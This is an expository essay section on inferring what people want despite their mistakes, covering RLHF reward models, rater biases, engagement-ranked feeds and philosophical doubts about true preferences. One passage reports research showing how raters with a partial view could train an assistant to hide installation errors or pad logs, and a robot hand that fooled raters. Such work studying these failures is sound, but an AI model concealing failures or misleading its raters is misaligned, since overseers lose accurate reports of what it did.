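| Loss aversion | The person would not risk €22 to win a million (R) | The extra weight on losses, but not whether it is an error; tests of related patterns disagree (E) | The person wants above all to avoid losses (R) |
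| Framing | The customer hardly cares about €5 (R) | The effect of the wording, but not whether it is an error (R) | The customer wants to avoid surcharges (R) |
| Habit | The smoker cares little about health (R) | Any mixture of habit and taste, including a real taste excused as habit (R) | Little evidence of any goal in Kosoy's version (R) |
| Addiction | The addict values the drug more than health (R) | Temptation, which may be right (R) | Getting the drug is a goal, if the addict pursues it skilfully (R) |
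| Social pressure | The person likes wine, or is indifferent to it (R) | The effect of company, but not whether the person welcomes it (R) | The person values conformity, or has no clear goal (R) |

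## What real choices and feedback show

Most entries in that table rest on simulations or reasoning from definitions. But companies already infer what real people want on a large scale when they train language models and rank social media feeds. Both applications treat people's choices as roughly rational, so they give some idea of how much systematic errors matter in practice.

### Training a language model on comparisons

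Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. The developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict these picks. They then train the language model until its answers score highly.

With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

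P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. Developers usually use the same β for every rater and question. Training looks for the scores that minimise

loss = −Σ log P(preferred answer)

over all the comparisons, which makes the raters' actual picks as probable as possible.

This loss fits raters' mistakes the same way it fits their values. Suppose three in four raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. With β = 1, the best-fitting scores rate the wrong answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Asking more raters would not correct this, and training would push the language model towards confident wrong answers.

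### Trusting some judgements less

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026, proposes a lower β for judgements that probably reflect a cognitive bias. Its main example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

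A language model acting as judge reads the question, the answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a bias. The formula for β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

β is one half when D = θ, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. For instance, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. Because the judge assesses the answer the rater picked, a rater who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps a high β.

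The researchers tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a typical biased one, and usually labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They used these labels to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. The table shows how often the model answered correctly on the larger set, which had about 29,000 questions. Before this training, it was right 42.4 percent of the time.

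| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller set, the adjusted method was right 49.2 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a fixed β, but this test had only 21 questions.

Lowering β equally for all labels did not help, because that changes only the scale of the scores and not their order. Adjusting β label by label works because it changes the balance between labels. When two answers have equal scores, each label pulls them apart with a force proportional to its β. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer therefore comes out ahead only if

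β of the correct label > 3 · β of each biased label

The method therefore works only if some raters are right. If all of them pick the biased answer, a lower β only weakens the evidence for that answer, and a β of zero would leave no evidence either way. Only a negative β could turn a biased judgement into evidence for the other answer, but the formula keeps β between 0 and 1.

An explicit error model can correct the direction of the inferred preference. An observer who knows that raters add 2 points for confidence can subtract them, which turns the confident answer's lead of 1.10 into a deficit of 0.90, even though most raters preferred that answer. But the observer has to know the size of the bias, whereas the judge only has to recognise that there is one.

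Even recognizing a bias can be difficult. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified most reliably, but by at most one point for the four types on which its accuracy was close to chance. A computer generated the biased labels, and every question had a known correct answer. A judge would have much more trouble with Mara's evenings, where people disagree about which choice is the mistake.

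### What people compare

RLHF can also go wrong if it misinterprets what a rater is comparing. When people judge short clips of behaviour, most methods assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this against the idea that people compare regret, meaning how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

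regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the value of a situation to someone who acts optimally from then on.

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. The last move has a reward of 50 and every other move has a reward of −1, so V(start) is 46. A clip of two moves towards the destination has a total reward of −2 and raises V to 48, for a regret of 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. A clip of two moves in the wrong direction has the same total reward but lowers V to 44, for a regret of 4. Because the totals are equal, the usual model predicts that people will choose between the clips at random, but most people would probably prefer the first.

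Knox and colleagues taught people the payoffs of a game like this and asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The final data contained 1,812 choices by 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 percent, so neither model predicted individual choices very well. The researchers still had to make an assumption about which choices were mistakes. They left out anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, on the grounds that such a person had misunderstood the game or was not paying attention.

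When the researchers had few choices to learn from, the regret model more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With larger sets of choices, both models did well.

An observer with the wrong model can also misread a sensible judgement. If a rater thinks that buying a lottery ticket was a bad decision even though it won, an observer who assumes that the rater judges by summed reward will conclude that the rater does not value the prize. Some errors in the reward cannot be detected from comparisons. Suppose each step in a game gives a reward of -1 until the player reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but the player now gets 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

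### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried instead to make people's answers fit the assumed model. They used the same kind of delivery game and compared each intervention with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
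| Show the sum or the regret beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. People taught to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to add up rewards.

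A closer fit between people's choices and the model did not always improve inference. People who had learned to add up rewards followed the summed-reward model more closely than the control group did, but the reward functions inferred from their choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the model's ambiguity, which remains even when people follow the model.

The rewording test replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. In a game with known payoffs, rewording the question can change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Outside a game, the wording may decide which values count. Mara might pick the evening with television if asked which of two evenings had the better immediate outcome, but the one when she went to bed if asked which reflected better decision-making.

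Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that these models rarely make different predictions in current language model training, which usually treats a whole answer as a single step. They expect the choice of model to matter more when raters judge longer tasks.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Longer tasks also make it harder for raters to know what an AI system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The raters sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

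*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. The rater in its model follows the Boltzmann model but compares the values they expect given what they can see. Every failure in the analysis therefore comes from the rater's limited view.

Suppose a software assistant tries to install a driver and fails, which is worth −5 to the user. If the log shows the error, the rater scores the attempt at −5. If the assistant hides the error, the outcome is worth −6, because the cause is harder to find. But the rater then sees a log with no entry about the driver, and has to guess what happened. If they think there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure, they score the attempt at 0.2 · (−6) = −1.2. Training on these scores would teach the assistant to hide errors, unless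 the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83 percent.

If the rater is too suspicious and doubts that a silent log can mean success, the assistant may instead learn to fill the log with details that nobody wants.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, it has failed in one or both of two basic ways, at least when the same events always look the same to the rater. Compared with the best policy, it either causes the rater to overestimate it more or gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less, or does both.

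An observer who knows exactly what the rater believes can do better, but may still not be able to infer the rater's values. Suppose an installation succeeds and the rater can't tell whether the assistant turned off error messages. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely and gives a score of 10, they may value each case at 10, or one at 0 and the other at 20. When there is no such ambiguity, an observer who is slightly wrong about the rater's beliefs will be only slightly wrong about their values.

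In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it three times. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

### Crediting what the rater thought had happened

Lang and Forré propose a more practical way to model a rater's beliefs. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume

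rater's score = Σ believed strength of each feature · its value

true value = Σ actual strength of each feature · its value

If a rater gives a clip 9 points because they are 90 percent convinced the hand grasped the ball, then grasping the ball is worth 10. The hand did not actually grasp it, so the clip is worth 0. This method uses the mistaken judgement as evidence about what the rater values, whereas a lower β would mostly discard it. It requires raters to notice every important feature at least some of the time, because they cannot reveal the value of something they never think is there.

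Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable language model instead. One copy of the model would process the full record of what happened. A second model would represent what the rater believes. It could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. They acknowledge that the instruction might change the model's answers without changing its internal representations. They have not tested the proposal.

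### When more engagement means less welfare

Social media companies mostly watch what users do and rarely ask them to compare two posts. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's program ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, shares and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user whose impulsive and reflective sides have inconsistent preferences. The platform aims to make the user better off but observes only engagement. In their model, users can get very little out of long sessions, and changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until the user suddenly quits.

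A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose the first video of a session is worth 3 to a viewer and each later one is worth −0.5, because the viewer has better things to do. After every video, the impulsive side plays another with probability p, so the average number of extra videos is p/(1 − p). The reflective side opens the app only if the whole session is worth more than 0.

| p | Videos per session | Value of the session | Does the viewer open the app? |
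|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 | No |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the company sees viewing more than double, but each session is worth less than half as much to the viewer. A further rise to 0.9 drives the viewer away. If the later videos were worth 0.5 each instead, the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the value of a session from 3.5 to 5. Kleinberg and his co-authors similarly find that whether more engagement helps users depends on how the content changes. Viewing time alone does not distinguish the two cases, but return visits or regret about the time spent might.

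### The posts people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the posts Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts Twitter would have shown, and also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

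Posts in Twitter's ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest posts. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average post in Twitter's ranking would be angrier than about 68 percent of the latest posts. The ranked posts were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents.

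Participants did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's program selected. But Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the latest posts. An observer who treated that time as a noisy choice would conclude that people wanted the ranked feed.

The comparison feed came from the accounts that participants had chosen to follow, which rules out thePossibility that angry posts get more engagement simply because people choose to follow angry accounts. The study doesn't prove that engaging with angry posts is a mistake. People may say they want calmer posts because that sounds better, or may not know what they enjoy. The researchers also built a third feed from the posts that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the person's existing views.

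Surveys are too slow to cover every post, so Milli's 2022 thesis uses a rarer signal to interpret the common ones. A click on "don't show me this" is strong evidence that a user does not value the post. A statistical model learns how replies, shares and other behaviour relate to that signal. For instance, if people often reply to the kinds of posts they also ask not to see, a reply is poor evidence that they value the post. Milli applied the method to millions of Twitter users and checked its results qualitatively.

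The method needs no separate theory of why people reply to posts they dislike, but it assumes that they use the button rationally. Like the bias judge and the survey, it improves on the original choices by adding a second source of evidence, which must be more trustworthy than the choices.

### Agency scores and real behaviour

No study appears to have used an agency score to infer a person's goals from real data. On a social media platform, Kosoy's version would give little weight to a habit of replying to every angry post, but might give more to a list of accounts carefully chosen over several years.

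The delivery game would allow a simpler first test, because participants also drove the van themselves after learning the payoffs. Researchers could check whether those payoffs score higher than rival goals, such as collecting coins. This would test whether the score can recover a goal that people adopt on request. Researchers would again need a second source of evidence about what a person wants to test whether the score can separate that person's own values from their mistakes.

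## Whether consistent values lie beneath the errors

A second source of evidence about what a person wants can help only if those wants are consistent. All three accounts assume that a utility function lies behind the person's mistakes, and they differ mainly in how they describe the mistakes. Several economists and philosophers doubt that such a function exists.

### Two prices for one mug

In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students how much a coffee mug was worth to them. Some students chose between getting a mug and getting various sums of money. Others received a mug and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, perhaps because people mind losing a mug more than they value gaining one.

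Few people would call the wording of the offer a good reason to double the price, but that doesn't show which price is wrong. If a buyer offers $5, an assistant that relies on the lower price would sell the mug, and one that relies on the higher price would keep it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists often have no basis for choosing between such answers. They criticise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct what people would have preferred if nothing had distorted their reasoning. Explicit error models are a clear example, since they estimate a bias to remove its effects.

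Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Households often buy electricity on a more expensive tariff than they need to, and paying less for the same electricity is better by any standard. But there is no outside standard for ranking a mug against $5, or Mara's sleep against her television.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard with the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and ask whether the position of the cake would still affect SuperReasoner's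 choice.

SuperReasoner knows what each option would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts settled which was better, he would work out the answer and act on it. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that the facts must settle it. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. If rationality required him to rank cake against fruit, he would have to make up a ranking, and nobody could learn from it what Joe had wanted all along.

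Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who purify preferences picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have no account of how this inner agent would arrive at consistent preferences. Slow, deliberate thought is one candidate for the inner agent, but it evolved later than fast, automatic responses and mainly supports them, so Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

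The present-bias model of Mara has the structure they object to. In the model, Mara values an episode at 6 and rest at 10 at any hour, but a bias halves the value of anything in the future. The model could predict her choices well even if nothing in her mind corresponded to the 6 and the 10.

The objection applies less directly to Kosoy's account, which infers a goal from a person's whole policy and does not divide the mind into a rational part and a shell. But she still tries to infer a single utility function, and Joe may not have one.

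Infante and colleagues do accept a more modest use of consistent models. An economist who maps unemployment may have to give everyone one home address, including people with two homes or none. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient could fit the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to a consistent model because someone has to decide, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

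### Wants that are vague

A defender of purification can drop the assumption of an inner agent and say that purified preferences are the ones a person *should* have, given what they care about. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) finds this view more plausible but argues that it fails for people whose attitudes are vague, using a choice between three flats as one example.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
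|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on more features will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences are circular, so they violate expected utility theory. Reversing any one of them gives a consistent ranking, but reversing the first puts C on top, the second D, and the third E. If the person has never settled how much floor space they would give up for a shorter commute, nothing about them determines which ranking is theirs.

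Thoma grants that rational people have consistent and complete preferences, but it does not follow that an observer can measure the welfare of someone who does not have them yet. When behaviour fits many utility functions, the observer may be unable to identify the true one. In Thoma's cases, however, there is no single true utility function, so even a record of the person's thoughts might not help.

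Calling the person indifferent between C and D doesn't solve the problem. Suppose D's building has flats of every size, and the largest is clearly better than C. A complete ranking has to include an exact size at which those flats become better than C, and most people have no such size in mind. Single desires can be vague too. Replacing one ornate door handle never makes a tacky flat tasteful, but replacing all the fixtures does. Someone who only wants a tasteful flat may be indifferent to each replacement and still prefer the refitted flat to the original.

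An inference program will still produce a ranking, because its prior or complexity penalty will make one score highest. If the ranking with E on top takes the fewest bits to describe, the program will choose it for a reason unrelated to the person. This may do little harm when an assistant has to pick a flat, since any of the three would suit. It does more harm if the assistant treats its pick as the person's true preference and steers them away from the other two. Thoma also warns that analysts tend to fill such gaps with their own values, for instance by assuming that people really want the healthier snack.

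Her argument applies only to vague attitudes, and she does not estimate how common they are. Mara may have a definite preference for sleep and fail to act on it.

### Reasons behind preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong thing to infer. People construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or good taste. Some of these values may have no common scale, in which case a single number for each outcome misrepresents them. Preferences also change over time and between contexts. The paper concludes that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

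Suppose Mara wants to be rested because she drives her children to school. An observer who records only that sleep is worth 10 to her will expect her to care just as much about sleep during the school holidays. A utility function could assign sleep a lower value in the holidays, but this observer would have to learn that value separately, while one who knew her reason could predict that it would be lower.

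The paper proposes that a general assistant instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant might set Mara's lock when she asks but refuse to make it unbreakable. It would still need some idea of what she wants, and the standards might not settle whether to obey her request at breakfast or her request at eleven. Few researchers have addressed such questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

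### Correcting mistakes without an inner agent

Economists can correct some mistakes without assuming an inner agent. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, calls "true preferences" fictions. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well off he is. He combines these feelings only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weight he gives each one may depend on the context.

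Bernheim separates judgements about what people want for its own sake from judgements about how to get it. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers that it had bananas in it, but it contains pears. She could have had a red box of apples. Her choice is a mistake because it conflicts with the one she would make if she could see the fruit. This definition avoids the circular reasoning in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, but infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

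Bernheim sets such misinformed choices aside and accepts the rest, even when they conflict. He then counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule comes from his earlier work with Antonio Rangel. If one person gave both of the median prices for the mug, the rule would imply that owning it is worth at least $3.12 and at most $7.12 to them. An assistant should buy the mug for $2 and refuse to pay $8, but the rule doesn't determine whether it should pay $5.

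Thoma sees this framework as one way to avoid the fallacy, because it leaves welfare undetermined where a person's attitudes are vague. Another way is to fill the gaps with other values, such as health, and say so. She considers the choice between the two partly moral and political.

If Mara watches because she wrongly thinks an episode lasts half an hour, Bernheim would discard her choices on those evenings. If she knows how long it lasts, her morning and evening choices both count, and the rule cannot rank sleep against television.

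An observer also can't apply the rule directly to noisy behaviour. In the Boltzmann model with β at 1, a person picks an option that is five units worse about once in 150 choices. Over a thousand choices they will almost certainly do so at least once, and a single slip removes the ranking. The observer would need an error model to decide which choices were slips.

### Values as a useful approximation

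Kosoy has often heard the objection that people have no utility function. Her main reply in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that this undermines the question of AI alignment itself, which makes sense only if people have more or less well-defined values. Asking whether an AI is aligned, good or safe means judging it by someone's values, and asking which AI to build means choosing according to those values.

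The description does not have to be exact. Kosoy compares it to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use because it works, even though it is not perfectly well defined. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, and in quantum physics particles have no exact positions.

This is close to the modest use of models that Infante and colleagues accept. But the uncertainty about the sun's centre is far too small to affect a calculation of the Earth's orbit, whereas the uncertainty about the mug is more than half its higher price. Kosoy's argument establishes that anyone who asks about alignment has to credit people with some values, but not that those values rank every pair of options. Bernheim's framework allows an economist to judge policies without assuming a complete ranking.

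Kosoy also defends expected utility by pointing to the theories built on it, such as game theory and control theory. She asks critics for a better alternative, or for a concrete problem that requires one. Bernheim's partial rankings are a possible alternative, though they have far less theory behind them.

### Errors that people keep

Kosoy's other argument is that people who learn of an irrational habit tend to change it. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, described doing so after he met a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. It consists of two choices:

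- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000

Like many people, Savage took the certain money in the first choice and the gamble with the larger prize in the second. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, $500,000 has utility 1 and $2,500,000 has utility x. The first choice requires 1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x must be below 1.1. The second requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1, and therefore no utility function fits both choices.

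Savage changed his second answer and wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original choices. We would expect this if Kosoy's argument is right. But Savage would have been just as consistent if he had changed his first answer instead. To decide, he imagined a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and found that he preferred the certain money. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. So a change of mind is evidence that something was wrong with the old choices, and weaker evidence that the new ones express what the person valued before.

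Other people know about the problem and keep the habit, like the smoker who regrets each cigarette but smokes every day. Kosoy could attribute this to limited resources, such as a lack of energy to resist. That may be right, but then the smoker's failure to change is not evidence either way about what the smoker values.

People's own judgments of their choices can help separate errors from values. Someone who turns down a favourable gamble may defend the choice, even after hearing the case against it, by saying that they simply hate losing money, while the smoker agrees that smoking is a mistake and smokes anyway. But an observer who relies on these judgments has to assume that they are sound, and Savage's judgment depended on which third choice he happened to think of.

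### Morning Mara and evening Mara

Perhaps Mara has no error to correct because she is, in effect, two people, each with consistent values. In the morning she ranks sleep above the episode by 5 to 3, and in the evening she ranks the episode above sleep by 6 to 5. She usually watches the episode because she makes the choice in the evening.

On every earlier day, Mara prefers to sleep that night, and she wants to watch the episode only when the evening comes. If each day's Mara had one vote, the Mara of that evening would lose. But the others give up nothing by voting against the episode, since only she would enjoy it. Whether she is mistaken or just outvoted depends on who should get a vote, which we can't determine from her behaviour.

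Economists have built models in which a person has a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one. Infante and colleagues find this reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit, but they are more sceptical when it is used to explain everyday inconsistencies, as in a model where students turn down risky bets in the laboratory because they have deliberately limited their own spending money. Bernheim compares the idea of several selves to a mild multiple personality disorder. He also doubts that a person's wish to act differently shows which of their choices reflects their values. If Norma says she wishes she could stop drinking so much, she would probably choose soda in advance, but this only adds another choice that conflicts with her choice of wine at the party.

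Kosoy suggests that several selves may behave as a single agent because of superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike can cooperate because each expects the others to reach the same decision. Suppose evening Mara assumes that tomorrow evening's Mara will do whatever she does tonight. Watching on both nights is worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her now, and sleeping on both is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so sleeping is better even by her evening standards. But watching tonight and sleeping tomorrow is worth 6 + 5 = 11, so she is tempted to make an exception, and tomorrow's Mara will be too. Her seven episodes suggest that her selves have not reached such cooperation.

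Kosoy accepts that the framework may need extending if the selves do not act as one. She mentions Nash bargaining as a tool for other problems; it picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If each Mara's fallback is never getting her way, the bargain is to sleep on half the evenings. If the fallback is what happens now, with seven episodes in ten evenings, any change would make one Mara worse off, so the bargain changes nothing. The observer would have to choose the fallback, and how much Mara sleeps would depend on that choice.

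### A goal that is too simple

An observer might also find a single consistent goal and still miss what the person would endorse on reflection. Kosoy's penalty for complexity favours simple goals, so it may favour happiness as a chemical state of the brain over what people would understand by happiness after long thought. Similarly, an observer could attribute to Mara the goal "feel rested" or the goal "be healthy and alert enough for the things that matter to her". The first is probably easier to describe, and in ordinary life she serves both by going to bed. But a pill that made her feel rested while ruining her health would serve only the first.

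Suppose the fuller goal takes 1,000 more bits to describe, and Mara makes 10,000 two-way choices that all fit it. If the score compares her choices with coin tosses, the fuller goal scores higher only if at least 131 of those choices conflict with the cruder goal, and few people are offered harmful pills that many times.

Kosoy's method uses a person's whole policy, including what Mara would do if someone offered her the pill. But expected utility weights each situation by its probability, so a program that took the pill could make up for it by doing slightly better on ordinary days. Mara's refusal would then add little to the score of the fuller goal. Observers who use noise models or explicit error models face the same problem if their priors favour simple utility functions.

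This objection can appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection even if, as the earlier objections about Joe and Savage suggest, reflection need not lead to a single answer. Mara does not need a complete set of values to reject the pill, because she could settle the conflict between sleep and television either way and refuse it in both cases. If she never takes the pill when she knows what it does, Bernheim's rule already ranks it below going without.
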